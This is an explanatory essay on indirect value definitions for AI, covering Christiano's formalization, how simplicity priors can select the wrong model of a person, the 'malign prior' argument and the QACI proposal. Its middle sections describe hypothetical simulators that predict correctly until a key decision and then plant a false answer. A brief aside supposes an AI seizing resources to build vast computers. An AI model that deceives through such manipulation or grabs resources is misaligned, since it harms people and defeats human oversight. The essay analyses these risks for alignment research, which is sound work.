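# Which computation counts as the specified deliberation in an indirect value definition

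## What it means to define values by the output of a deliberation

An indirect value definition defines what is valuable by referring to the output of some process of reflection instead of stating values directly. A direct definition might name happiness, knowledge and friendship and give each a weight, while an indirect one has the form "whatever these people would conclude after long reflection". The approach is also called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Indirect normativity*, a topic page of the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

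Defining values by the output of a deliberation is attractive because nobody has a complete list of what matters, and a powerful machine working from a bad list could do irreversible damage. The definition lets its author leave the philosophical questions to people with more time. But the author then has to specify those people precisely enough for a machine to distinguish their reflection from anything that merely resembles it.

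### Christiano's definition of 2012

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), tried to write such a definition down in full in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He thought it was the first precise goal to meet what he called the "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats and the result would not obviously be terrible. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

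The definition starts with H, a mathematical model of one person. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), defines H as the simplest system that would match high-resolution data collected about a real human. Given what the person would see as input, H outputs what the person would do.

Hypothetically, a person, H, sits in front of T, a computer with unlimited memory and speed. T is the easy part to specify, because mathematicians already have an exact description of an unlimited computer in the Turing machine, a simple abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. H types in programs, reads the results and carries on thinking. He can build himself a pleasant place to work, make copies of himself for company, or simulate whole worlds. The definition must carefully specify what T does with a program that never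 stops. Cutting programs off after a million years would catch most accidents, but H will eventually want to run something longer, and no general method can tell very long runs from endless ones.

When the person finishes, the arrangement returns a number U, say between 0 and 1. An AI that adopts the definition tries to make U as high as possible.

U can depend on what the AI does, even though U is the output of a fixed program that takes no outside input, and that output is no more open to influence than the thousandth digit of pi. The people inside the deliberation have unlimited computing power, so they can simulate worlds like ours, find the AI in them, look at what it did and choose U accordingly. The AI considers each action it could take, estimates what U would probably be if it took that action, and picks the action with the highest expected U.

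Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* has a more compact version that avoids this puzzle. It defines U(w) as how good Christiano would judge a possible world w to be after an idealized process of reflection, and U′(a) as how good he would judge an action a to be after the same process. The AI picks the action with the highest expected U′(a). Scoring actions has an advantage over scoring worlds, since the definition need not specify how to reason from actions to the worlds they lead to. The reflection can work that out too. The reflection must be able to understand the consequences of actions, but only as well as the AI does, because consequences the AI can't foresee won't affect its choice anyway.

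### Reasoning about the number without running the program

Nobody could run this program, because it calls for centuries of emulated thought and a computer that cannot exist. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay on Bostrom's book, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is easy to define, and mathematicians know a good deal about it even though they have no hope of computing it exactly. It is less than half the bound, because no even number above 2 is prime. The prime number theorem gives a close estimate of it and implies that roughly one number in 9 × 10^29 near the bound is prime.

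An AI could treat U in the same spirit. It may have no idea what the person would finally say about the hard cases, and still be confident that he would score a world full of torture very low. As long as it is uncertain about the rest, it can act sensibly under that uncertainty, as people do about their own future opinions. (It might also decide that the best way to learn more is to build enormous computers and run as much of the program as it can, and this would be a bad outcome for anyone living where the computers go.)

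One objection to the comparison with primes uses a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file in such a way that nobody can feasibly recover the file from it. Suppose the definition replaces the brain data with their hash and an instruction to try every possible file until one matches. If the hash is long enough that only the true file matches, H stays the same and so does U. People who know where the hash came from can still say that torture would score badly. An AI that has only the text of the definition cannot, because it would first have to break the hash. So an AI cannot always draw the conclusions that people can about U. A possible reply is that the AI could notice how well humans predict each other, and then use their predictions or ask them. But to ask a useful question, the AI already needs a workable model of humans, and it is not obvious where a weak early system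 would get one.

The objection counts against the definition's usefulness but not its precision. The version with the data and the version with the hash specify the same program and the same number, although both are harder to work out from the hash.

### Bad reasoning and the wrong reasoner

Such a deliberation could go wrong in several ways. A person confined for a century with one moral question might grow resentful and answer out of spite. Given a computer that can supply any pleasure, he might never work on the question. He would also realize fairly soon that he was living in a hypothetical, which could change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter, perhaps so much that he ranks himself above the biological humans he was meant to help. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds a political objection about why everyone should accept a "philosopher-sovereign" and whose brain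 it would be.

In all these cases, the definition identifies the right person. The problem is how he reasons or how far anyone should trust him.

A definition can also fail earlier, by picking out the wrong process. The intended deliberation is the process of reflection that the author had in mind, and the pointer is the part of the definition meant to pick it out. If the pointer fits something else, the person's wisdom and patience don't help, because the output doesn't come from their deliberation. Someone can be entirely happy with idealized reflection as a source of values and still be wrong about which process the definition has picked.

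A rough test for telling the two failures apart is to ask whether the actual person, put in the situation the definition describes, would have done the same thing. If he would also have answered out of spite, the fault is in the reasoning. Otherwise, the definition refers to the wrong process.

The test does not always give a clear answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so a modeller might leave hunger out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of the basis for human empathy, so it is unclear whether a model that never gets hungry is the same person in better conditions or a different person. The essay concludes that every such modelling decision is a hidden decision about values, which seems right. It also means that the boundary between bad reasoning and the wrong reasoner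 depends on how precisely the author has described the situation.

### People, programs and particles

The second failure is possible because of a mismatch in ontology, the set of things that a theory or model contains. The definition refers to a person, but a physical model of the world contains particles and fields, and the mathematics of computation contains programs. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, each hypothesis about the world is a program that outputs what the agent observes, and no line of the program has to be labeled "person". Somebody has to translate "person" into the model's terms. People do this in conversation without noticing. A friend who is asked "What would Ada say?" will think about Ada and won't consider whether the speaker meant a list of Ada's old answers, but a search through all possible programs will also find the list.

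Suppose Ada has answered 1,000 yes/no questions and somebody has kept her answers. These answers are the record, the data about her on which the pointer relies. Under the definition, the answer that counts for question 1,001 is the one she would give after long reflection. The question is a hard one: would a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living be better than a small population of very happy people? Suppose also that Ada, with centuries to think and good conditions for thinking, would answer "no".

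The word "would" makes the definition a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen under conditions that never occur. Ada will not live for centuries, so she will never give this answer, and the definition needs something else to stand in for her.

The specified deliberation could be a program, a function, or a physical process. A program is a finite text of instructions. A function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of how the outputs are produced. Many programs compute the same function, much as two spreadsheets can reach the same total by different formulas. A physical process is a series of events in space and time, such as an afternoon of activity in a brain or a chip, and has no text attached. It implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out, and people disagree about when this happens.

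Definitions like Christiano's use simplicity to choose among programs, so they need a way to measure it. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A thousand "yes" answers have a very short description, but a thousand answers chosen by coin flips will almost always need about 1,000 bits. Ada's answers presumably fall in between, since her views on some questions help predict her views on related ones.

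A simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The best-known example is the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that it covers all Turing machines that output strings when run with no input, and weights them by description length. In the usual form, a program of L bits gets a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

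### Five candidates for Ada

A candidate is any computation or physical process that might satisfy the pointer. All five of these agree with Ada's 1,000 recorded answers.

- (a) A faithful emulation of Ada, where an emulation is a program meant to reproduce how a particular brain works, and so how the person would respond to new situations. After centuries of simulated reflection it answers "no".
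- (b) A table of her 1,000 recorded answers, with one more line that gives "yes" to everything else. It answers "yes".
- (c) A faithful emulation inside a simulated world. The operator of that world lets the first 1,000 answers through and alters answer 1,001 from "no" to "yes".
- (d) A statistical imitation, fitted to Ada's answers and perhaps to those of many other people. It gives whatever answer somebody with her record would most likely give, which could be either.
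- (e) A program that somebody has written quite differently from (a), with other internal steps, and that gives the same answer as (a) to every possible question.

Candidate (a) is the intended deliberation, or as close to it as a program can come. If the pointer requires only agreement with the record, the table is a lookalike, because it satisfies the pointer but departs from the intended deliberation. Candidate (c) is also a lookalike, and it is a decoy if the operator built it so that the pointer would select it. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already raised the worry that a rule based on simplicity could select a simulated and altered person.

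The statistical imitation is a less clear case. It may well answer "no", but it would do so because people like Ada tend to say "no" when asked. The definition was meant to find out what she would think after centuries, when her opinions might be very different from theirs.

Program (e) does not give a wrong answer. It is input-output equivalent to program (a), meaning that both give the same output for every input. Someone who cares only about the verdict will accept either program, but someone who thinks Ada's reflection has to take place, step by step, will first want to check how (e) computes its output.

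Asking more questions of the same kind would not rule out the table. With 2,000 recorded answers, it has 2,000 lines instead of 1,000 and still returns "yes" for any further question. Every finite record is compatible with both answers to the next question, so the record alone cannot determine what Ada would say.

### The parts of a pointer

The pointer therefore needs more than a record. It has five parts, and Christiano's 2012 definition includes something for each, though not always explicitly.

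| Part | What it settles | In Christiano's definition | In Ada's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Which data about the person the pointer relies on | High-resolution data about one human | 1,000 yes/no answers |
| Selection rule | Which of the candidates that fit the record to choose | The simplest system that matches | Still open |
| New situation | What the chosen candidate faces | The unlimited computer T | Question 1,001, with centuries to think |
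| Readout | Which feature of the process is its answer, and how to decode it | The number returned at the end | One "yes" or "no" |
| Standard of sameness | How far a candidate may differ from the person's own reflection and still count | Agreement with the data | Still open |

Each candidate exposes a problem with a different part of the definition. A selection rule that accepts any program matching the record would accept the lookup table. Choosing the simplest such program is the obvious fix, but it has its own problems. The imitation fails in the new situation. It doesn't reflect, so running it for extra centuries doesn't change its output.

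Candidate (c) is a problem of readout. The emulated brain in it really is a faithful copy of Ada's, and it really does arrive at "no". Two signals then compete for the title of her answer: the one that leaves the emulated brain and the one that leaves the simulated world after the operator has changed it. A definition that reads only the final output of the program gets the altered one. To get the other, its author would have to say where in the program Ada stops and her surroundings begin, and a record of yes/no answers contains nothing about that. (Christiano's reformulation of 2021 refers to actual people.)

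The standard of sameness is the part an author is most likely to leave out, because there has only ever been one Ada and nobody needs such a standard in ordinary life. But programs (a) and (e) would give the same answer to any question anyone could ask them, and people who agree about all the answers may still disagree about whether (e) is Ada reflecting.

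## Choosing the simplest program that fits a record of the person

Christiano's definition finds its deliberator by searching for a program. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a thread about naming his proposal, he describes the target of the search as "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". The rule has four steps.

1. List every program that some fixed computer can run.
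2. Put the recorded questions to each program, and discard any program that fails to reproduce the recorded answers.
3. Take the shortest program left, or keep all of them and weight each by 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits.
4. Put the new situation to whatever is left after step 3, and read off the answer.

Nobody could finish step 2, but a definition only needs the answer to exist.

The weighted version of step 3 uses the Solomonoff prior, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard formulas. If x is the record, written as a string of answers, then

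M(x) = the sum of 2^(−L(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next answer is "no" is

M(no | x) = M(x followed by "no") / M(x).

Suppose only three programs fit a record, with lengths of 10, 11 and 13 bits, and the shortest outputs "yes" next while the other two output "no". Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 4 : 1, so "yes" gets 8/13, or about 62%. Taking the shortest program gives "yes" outright. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) connects the weighted version with Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses, and Epicurus' principle, which keeps every hypothesis consistent with the observations. Christiano's rule follows Occam's razor but not Epicurus' principle.

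### What a thousand answers can determine

Candidate (b), the table, lists Ada's 1,000 answers and then prints "yes" forever. It needs 1,000 bits for the answers and perhaps 50 for the instructions, so no program longer than 1,050 bits can be the shortest fit to her record, however faithful it is. A stand-alone emulation of a human brain would be far longer. Suppose it takes a billion bits, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. Under the weighted rule, its weight is then 2^(−999,998,950) times the table's, which is effectively zero.

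The table probably isn't the shortest program either. Ada's answers have patterns, and a 200-bit program made of a few rules of thumb might get 900 of them right. Listing the 100 exceptions takes about 470 more bits, for a total of about 670, which is 380 fewer than the table. This program answers question 1,001 by rule of thumb too, so even if the answer happens to be "no", it isn't the result of reflection.

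A longer record would eventually favour the emulation. With n answers, the rule-of-thumb program has a length of about 200 + 0.47n bits, because each answer adds 0.47 bits on average to the list of exceptions. The emulation stays at a billion bits, assuming it gets every answer right. It becomes the shorter of the two when

n > (1,000,000,000 − 200) / 0.47, or about 2.1 billion answers.

Ada would need about a century to give that many answers, at one a second for sixteen hours a day. Better shallow models would also have replaced the crude one long before then. A model that is right 95% of the time adds about 0.29 bits per answer, which raises the threshold to roughly 3.5 billion answers.

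The shortest program generally includes a fact about Ada only if including it saves more bits in describing the record than the fact takes up. A fact that never affected a recorded answer is left out, unless it comes along with something else that is included. How she would revise her opinions in her fortieth year of thinking about population ethics presumably never affected a recorded answer.

With a detailed brain scan, the record may contain far more bits than the shortest description of the person, and a table has to hold all of them. Neurons follow roughly similar rules, so a program that states the rules once and then lists the connections can be much shorter than the raw data. (Random noise from the scanner adds about the same number of bits to every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking.) But a single scan records only one moment, and the shortest program that reproduces it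 may be little more than a compressed image file, with nothing in it about what the brain does next. To favour an emulation, the record has to show the brain at work in enough different situations that including the true rules makes the whole program shorter.

Christiano thinks the fragility of brains makes a precise specification easier. A small mistake in a model of Ada could leave something that isn't Ada at all, but if the slightly wrong model soon starts to mispredict, observations of her quickly rule it out. He compares the brain to a computer, which does nothing useful after someone flips a few of its bits at random. That fragility has little bearing on predictions about a computer whose bits nobody is flipping.

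He seems right about random damage, but his reply does not cover a model whose mistakes all come after the record ends. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses a worse case, in which something in the search space can place an error exactly where it does the most damage. Good average performance gives little protection against such an error.

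### The universe as a short description of Ada

Even with a perfect recording of Ada's brain at work, the shortest program that fits the recording may not be a stand-alone emulation of her brain. Christiano pointed out in 2011 that if the universe is deterministic and has a succinct description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will consist essentially of that description plus directions for finding the person in it.

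*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay by Mark Xu, compares four programs that predict what somebody will type next. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, a third the entire universe from the beginning of time, and the fourth a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. The universe began in a simpler state than the Earth is in, so the program for the universe can be shorter than the program for the Earth. It takes enormously longer to run, but the Solomonoff prior depends only on a program's length. However, Xu expects the instruction that picks out the typing from the simulation to be very complicated. If physics involves chance, the program also needs bits to specify how the chance events turned out.

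To illustrate how much the shortcut could matter, suppose the laws of physics take 1,500 bits, the starting conditions 400, and the directions for finding and decoding Ada's answers another 1,500, for a total of 3,400. The program that simulates the universe then becomes a simpler fit than the 200-bit rule of thumb after about 6,800 answers, compared with 2.1 billion for the stand-alone emulation.

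That program contains a real Ada, but only as part of the history of one universe. After answer 1,000, it continues with whatever happens next at that spot, which may be Ada asking for lunch, and it has no place for the unlimited computer T. Somebody would still have to separate Ada from her surroundings and connect her to new ones. Christiano objected that we learn nothing about the human alone from such a description.

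### When somebody else runs the simulation

The 2011 post also describes how something like candidate (c) could arise. An agent with far greater resources simulates the person, predicts what she will say, and alters her environment to control the result of the experiment without her realizing it. In 2016 Christiano generalized this worry, arguing that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", meaning that much of its weight may go to programs containing agents who want to manipulate whoever relies on it.

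In Xu's version, some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes and spreads until it controls most of its surroundings. These beings work out that people elsewhere are using a simplicity prior to make an important decision, and that whatever appears in certain easily described places in their own universe will count as a prediction under that prior. They simulate those people and write correct predictions in those places until something depends on a prediction, and then they write a false one.

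Xu tries to estimate how short such a program could be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The rule takes 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for reading off the output, which makes 16 bytes at the low end, and then widens the range to 10–1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, because Xu assumes that an 8-by-8 block of cells is enough to give rise to intelligent life and offers this as a non-expert's guess.

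Whether (c) beats (a) depends on a sum that the researcher Wei Dai set out in a comment, quoted in Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Each program's length is the combined description length of its laws, its starting conditions given those laws, and the directions for where to read the answers. The next table applies the sum to Ada, again with invented numbers. It uses the shortest form of (a), Ada in her own universe, and assumes the record is long enough to have eliminated the tables and shallow models.

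| Part of the program | (a) Ada in her own universe | (c) Ada in the operator's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 1,500 bits | 1,500 bits |
| Starting conditions | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Where to read the answers and how to decode them | 1,500 bits | 1,200 bits |
| Instruction to change answer 1,001 | none | none |
| Total | 3,400 bits | 3,100 bits |

Here (c) is 300 bits shorter than (a), so it is chosen under the shortest-program rule and has 2^300 times the weight of (a) under the weighted rule. Program (c) needs no instruction to change answer 1,001, because the operator's decision to interfere is already part of the history it simulates.

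The operator's advantage is in the third row. Ada's real answers are on a sheet of paper in an ordinary room, while the operator can display his copy somewhere easy to describe. Wyeth added that simulators would only bother with decision makers, which saves most of the bits needed to distinguish an inhabited planet from places like the inside of a star. But Wyeth was not sure that this would save more bits than are needed to describe the simulators' physics. If the operator's universe needed 350 extra bits for its laws and starting conditions, (a) would be 50 bits shorter.

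The number of simulations also matters under the weighted rule. A trillion is about 2^40, so a trillion simulations that each need 30 bits more than (a) would together outweigh (a) by a factor of about 1,000, even though it remains the shortest program. Wei Dai relies on this effect in a comment about a hypothetical civilization running a trillion copies at once.

Simulators can also concentrate on targets worth influencing. Xu guesses that they would care only about the one universe in a million to a billion where people use a version of the prior that favours them, and only about the one decision in a thousand that is important. Together these guesses give a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits. An indirect value definition would be about the most tempting target for simulators. Xu considers Christiano's idea of a desperate humanity using the Solomonoff prior to construct the goal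 that controls its entire future, and expects the resulting goal to represent some simulated universe.

### Objections to the simulator argument

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a simplicity prior should work against hidden agendas. Each extra bit of instructions for an agent halves a theory's prior weight, and elaborate scheming would probably need many more than ten bits. They add that each such alteration could also make the theory's predictions worse, which would count against it further.

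This objection works against a program whose agenda somebody has to write by hand. Xu had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that the simulators' plan develops as the simulated universe runs, so it doesn't have to be written into the program, and that agents who want influence later have every reason to predict perfectly until then. Bengio and colleagues consider a narrower kind of theory, a collection of causal variables with a few direct links each, and a universe full of evolving life may have no short description in that form. Their objection therefore seems stronger for theories of that kind than for a search through all programs. They also say the threat needs more research.

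nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, doubts that the simulators could understand their target. They need a gap between the computing power it takes to use the prior and the power it takes to understand it well enough to control it. A reply under nostalgebraist's post says such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ widely in efficiency. For an indirect value definition, the gap is as wide as it could be, since the definition refers to an unlimited search. The simulators still have to guess the outcome of a search that they cannot run themselves.

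Wyeth adds that the simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because very late moments may take too many bits to specify. It must also contain a lot of accessible computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. Even if all this holds, their programs lose weight over time, because each moment when the simulators might have interfered but didn't is evidence against those programs, and moments that are easy to single out become rarer.

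That last consideration helps a system that makes repeated predictions, but it does little for Ada. The record stops at answer 1,000, the definition uses answer 1,001, and no later observation can correct a mistake. The same problem limits a guarantee that one commenter on Wyeth's post relies on. Solomonoff induction's total prediction error exceeds that of any program P in its search by at most K(P) bits, where K(P) is the description length of P. If P is the 3,400-bit version of (a), the bound is about 3,400 bits. With the weights in the table, Ada's real answer gets a probability of about 2^(−300), an error of 300 bits, which is well within the bound.

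Wyeth concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Much of the dispute has been in blog posts, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten of them from June 2018 to April 2025. Their disagreements are often about what would evolve in simple universes and what it would want, which nobody can check. The argument therefore doesn't establish that (c) beats (a). But anyone who relies on simplicity to select Ada needs (a) to beat (c), and nobody has established that either.

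### Penalties on running time and memory

A speed prior, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, penalizes the programs that simulate universes much too little to matter here, even though they all take an absurdly long time to run. Suppose it takes 2^400 steps to simulate the universe as far as Ada, and 2^80 steps to run the stand-alone emulation. The universe program's score rises from 3,400 bits to 3,800, and the emulation's from a billion to a billion and 80. The penalty would reverse the order of (a) and (c) only if (c) took more than 2^300 times as many steps as (a).

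A hard limit is more effective. A limit of 2^90 steps excludes both universes but allows the emulation. A memory limit set above what a brain needs and below what a planet needs would have a similar effect. But under either limit, the emulation must again compete with tables and shallow models, which are short and fast, so the record again has to be billions of bits long. Harsher penalties make this worse. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign, because every step of their computation needs its own parameters. But if every step of a program needs at least one bit of its own, no program that takes more than 1,050 steps can beat the table of Ada's answers, which rules out emulating a brain.

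The same post considers a case very close to an indirect value definition, where people want to predict what a human will say after thinking for a year in a sealed room. The post expresses doubt that a speed prior would keep simulators out, because a program need not run their universe in full if it can reason abstractly and quickly about what someone in such a simulation would probably see. A commenter objects that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to find out which answer they chose. That objection seems strong when the program must reproduce a detailed recording of Ada's brain, and weaker when it only has to guess yes/no answers. Xu also mentions AI researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program can contain a search that produces slower programs, which could have aims of their own.

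Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, thinks it is a mistake to blame the attack on the fact that the Solomonoff prior ignores running time. In a review of Xu's essay, she argues that the attack needs a bias towards simple explanations, enough reasoning power to work out what simulators would do, and hypotheses that refer directly to an agent's own observations. She would change the third condition, under which each hypothesis needs a rule connecting its world to the observations, and the simulators win by making that rule short. She has also suggested supplying some of the parts that take many bits to specify, such as a model of physics, without counting their length. Supplying physics helps (a) and (c) equally in the table. Supplying directions to the real Ada would cut (a) to 1,900 bits, and it would win easily, but a person would then have to write those directions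 instead of relying on the search for simplicity to find her.

The choice of computer raises a similar difficulty, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) takes the malign-prior arguments to show that this choice can matter. An author could make the emulation of Ada one symbol long, but only by first building the emulation into the language. Xu considers making the choice depend on precise historical data, so that simulators can't easily predict which version of the prior people will use. This might deter some simulators, but an operator who already simulates Ada's world in full detail would have the data anyway.

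A richer record helps less against (c) than any of these does. It rules out the tables and many of the shallow models, but the operator's simulation matches every observation until the operator interferes, so even a thousand times as much data from the same period would fit both programs equally well.

### Behaviour and preferences

Simplicity also fails at the related task of inferring what a person wants from what the person does. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the person into a reward function R, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The behaviour is a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation, so p(R) = π.

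Many pairs give the same policy. Three of them are very simple once the policy is known:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function made negative

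On these accounts Ada wants nothing, or always does exactly what she wants, or always does the opposite. A short program can compute π from any pair that produces it, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three. So, in any reasonable language, all three are at most a constant longer than the shortest possible pair. The paper also shows that if (p, R) fits, then so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, and that the two pairs are nearly the same length. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

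They argue less formally that the pair most people would call reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to account for every bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as an error, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them.

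Christiano's definition avoids this result because it doesn't separate Ada's preferences from her mistakes. It needs only a program that behaves as she does, biases included, and leaves her to work out which of her habits are errors. But Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy. Ada's record gives only 1,000 points of her policy, and none come from a situation where she has centuries to think and an unlimited computer, so the simplest policy that fits those points may not be hers.

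## Locating the deliberation inside a physical world

A definition can also point to a time and place where the real Ada could do the thinking, instead of using a model of her. *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (Leake and Persson, 2023) proposes such a definition. QACI stands for question-answer counterfactual interval. The interval starts when a question file appears on somebody's computer and ends when an answer file appears, perhaps a week later. The answer that counts is whatever the answer file would have contained if the question file had been different.

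Leake explains the procedure through a conversation between anime characters in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. Applied to Ada, it would work roughly like this. On Monday her laptop fills a file with several gigabytes of random bits, and she opens it immediately. If she sees a readable question, she spends the week on it and saves an answer, but if she sees noise, she has nothing to do. In reality she sees noise, because random bits practically never form a question. The definition specifies taking the state of the world on that Monday, replacing the noise with question 1,001, running the laws of physics forward, and searching for her answer.

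A short program for the whole universe also contains a real Ada, but it provides no way to ask her a new question. QACI provides one by changing a file. Nobody has to specify the boundary between Ada and her surroundings, because the program contains both.

Files are also easier to point to than most things. A file is a string of bits, and QACI only needs one with the right causal connection to a human. In the discussion of *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, Orthogonal argues that getting an AI to maximize diamonds would be harder, because someone would first have to define "diamond" in a way that holds whatever physics turns out to be.

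A week is much less than the centuries Ada was supposed to have. But her answer can be a mathematical expression, which the definition evaluates however much computation that takes, and the expression can include further uses of QACI. Ada can therefore finish her week by writing notes for another Ada, who starts on the same Monday with those notes as her question. A century of thought takes about 5,200 such weeks. She can also give the same task to several copies of herself, in case a truck hits one of them. (She could run something dangerous with all that computing power, and Leake accepts that users would have to be careful, perhaps running nothing expensive until they can prove it safe.)

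The definition finds the location of the question file once, at the start, and all these weeks reuse it. If the definition had to find the file again each week and succeeded 99% of the time, a chain of 100 weeks would have only a 37% chance of pointing to Ada throughout. At the end, Ada returns a function that scores each of the AI's possible actions between 0 and 1.

### Taking a file out of the world

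A world-state is the complete state of a universe at one moment. QACI uses a program f to split a world-state ω into a file b and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ. A second program g combines τ with a different file b′ of the same length to produce a complete world-state.

Suppose the entire world is the string 10110010 and the file is its third to fifth bits, 110. Then f returns 110, and τ consists of the 10 before it and the 010 after it. To insert 001, g returns 10001010. In a real universe, f would have to describe how a memory chip stores bits and where to find Ada's laptop.

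The definition doesn't give f and g. It considers every pair of programs that passes two tests:

- f finds the original file in ω, so f(ω) = (b, τ).
- For every possible file b″ of the same length, f recovers what g inserted, so f(g(b″, τ)) = (b″, τ).

Leake suspects that these tests may leave too much freedom. For example, g could insert the new question and also scramble the rest of the world, using the question as the key. If f can unscramble the world, f and g pass both tests, even though the changed world no longer contains anyone who could read the question.

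The definition therefore also compares histories. Its measure of shared past, S(ω, ω′), is high when the same earlier world-states often lead to both ω and ω′. A world that differs from ours only in the contents of one file could easily have branched off from ours recently, but a scrambled world probably could not have.

### How much weight a location gets

A location, written γ, is a rule that takes any file of the right length and returns the world-state with that file inserted. In slightly simplified notation, the weight that Leake and Persson give to a location is

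weight(γ) = sum over pairs (f, g) of K(f, g) × sum over ω in E(f, g) of δ(ω) × average over b′ of [ S(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (R_g + R_f) ]

where the first sum covers only pairs that pass the tests and produce γ, and

- K(f, g) is the weight of the pair under a simplicity prior
- δ(ω) is the mass of ω in a distribution that favours states soon after some starting point
- E(f, g) is the set of states with the highest δ among those where f finds the file
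- R_g and R_f are the numbers of steps that g takes to insert b′ and f takes to read it back.

The version above chooses the earliest fitting state once for each pair (f, g), which the explanation accompanying the original formula makes clear is the intended reading. The printed formula, however, also lists τ among the variables of the outer sum. Read literally, it would require a separate choice for each τ. Since τ describes everything outside the file, almost every state has its own τ and would count as the earliest state for that τ.

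For K, Leake and Persson suggest giving a program of L bits that outputs the pair after n steps a weight proportional to

1 / (2^L × (n + 1))²

Squaring the weight 2^(−L) keeps the sum over all strings finite. There are 2^L strings of length L, so without the square every length would contribute the same total and the sum would be infinite. The square also doubles the effect of each bit on the exponent, so a description ten bits shorter gets 2^20 (about a million) times the weight, compared with about a thousand times under the usual Solomonoff weighting.

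Running time matters much less than description length. The formula divides by R_g + R_f only once, so ten extra bits of description reduce its value as much as a millionfold increase in the time that f and g take.

The simplicity prior also gives extremely little weight to pairs in which the program f contains a copy of the question file. Such a program could "find" the file almost anywhere, but it would have to store tens of billions of bits. The broader worry that a flexible enough mapping can find any computation in any object also applies here. Programs may share other information, which then counts only once towards their complexity. A separate string ξ might describe how to read a laptop's memory, and the searches for the question and the answer can both use it. This favours answers stored in the same way as the question.

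### Putting events in order

The definition identifies our world using two more files, called observations. They are very large and might include a copy of Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's own code and an explanation of the plan. Somebody makes one before the question file and the other after it, but before starting the AI. Leake rejects encouraging ξ to share information with the observations, because f could then return them as constants instead of finding them in the world. The search has five steps.

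1. Starting from a possible initial state of the universe, find a later state that contains the first observation.
2. Find the second observation in the future of the first.
3. Find the question file in the future of the first observation, and require it to come before the second.
4. Replace the contents of the question file with the new question.
5. Find an answer in the future of the changed state.

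The rule in step 3 requires the second observation's state to have more mass in the future of the question's state than the question's state has in the future of the second observation's state. Leake calls this "a bit hacky".

Step 5 has no such rule. Leake's explanation starts with the idea that the AI must come after the answer, so that it can't influence the answer. But the final formula only requires the second observation to come after the question, and doesn't require the answer to appear before somebody starts an AI in the changed history. Leake lists the possibility that someone might launch a hostile superintelligence during Ada's week as an open problem.

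### What the signature does

Nobody knows in advance what Ada will answer, so the definition covers every possible answer and weights each one by how easily a pair of programs can find it. Without a further requirement, the answer with the most weight would be something like a long row of zeros, which is easy to find almost anywhere.

An answer therefore counts only if it carries a signature. When Ada saves an answer π to the question q′, her computer calculates a hash of the two and puts it in front:

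signed answer = H(π followed by q′) followed by π

The hash is 2^31 bits long, or about 268 megabytes. No such string will turn up by chance, and a signed answer to one question isn't valid for another. The formal post barely explains the signatures, and one reader couldn't see any purpose in them.

An ordinary digital signature depends on a secret key. QACI's signature has no secret, so anyone who can calculate H can sign any answer to any question. The signature therefore protects the definition from accidental answers but not from forged ones.

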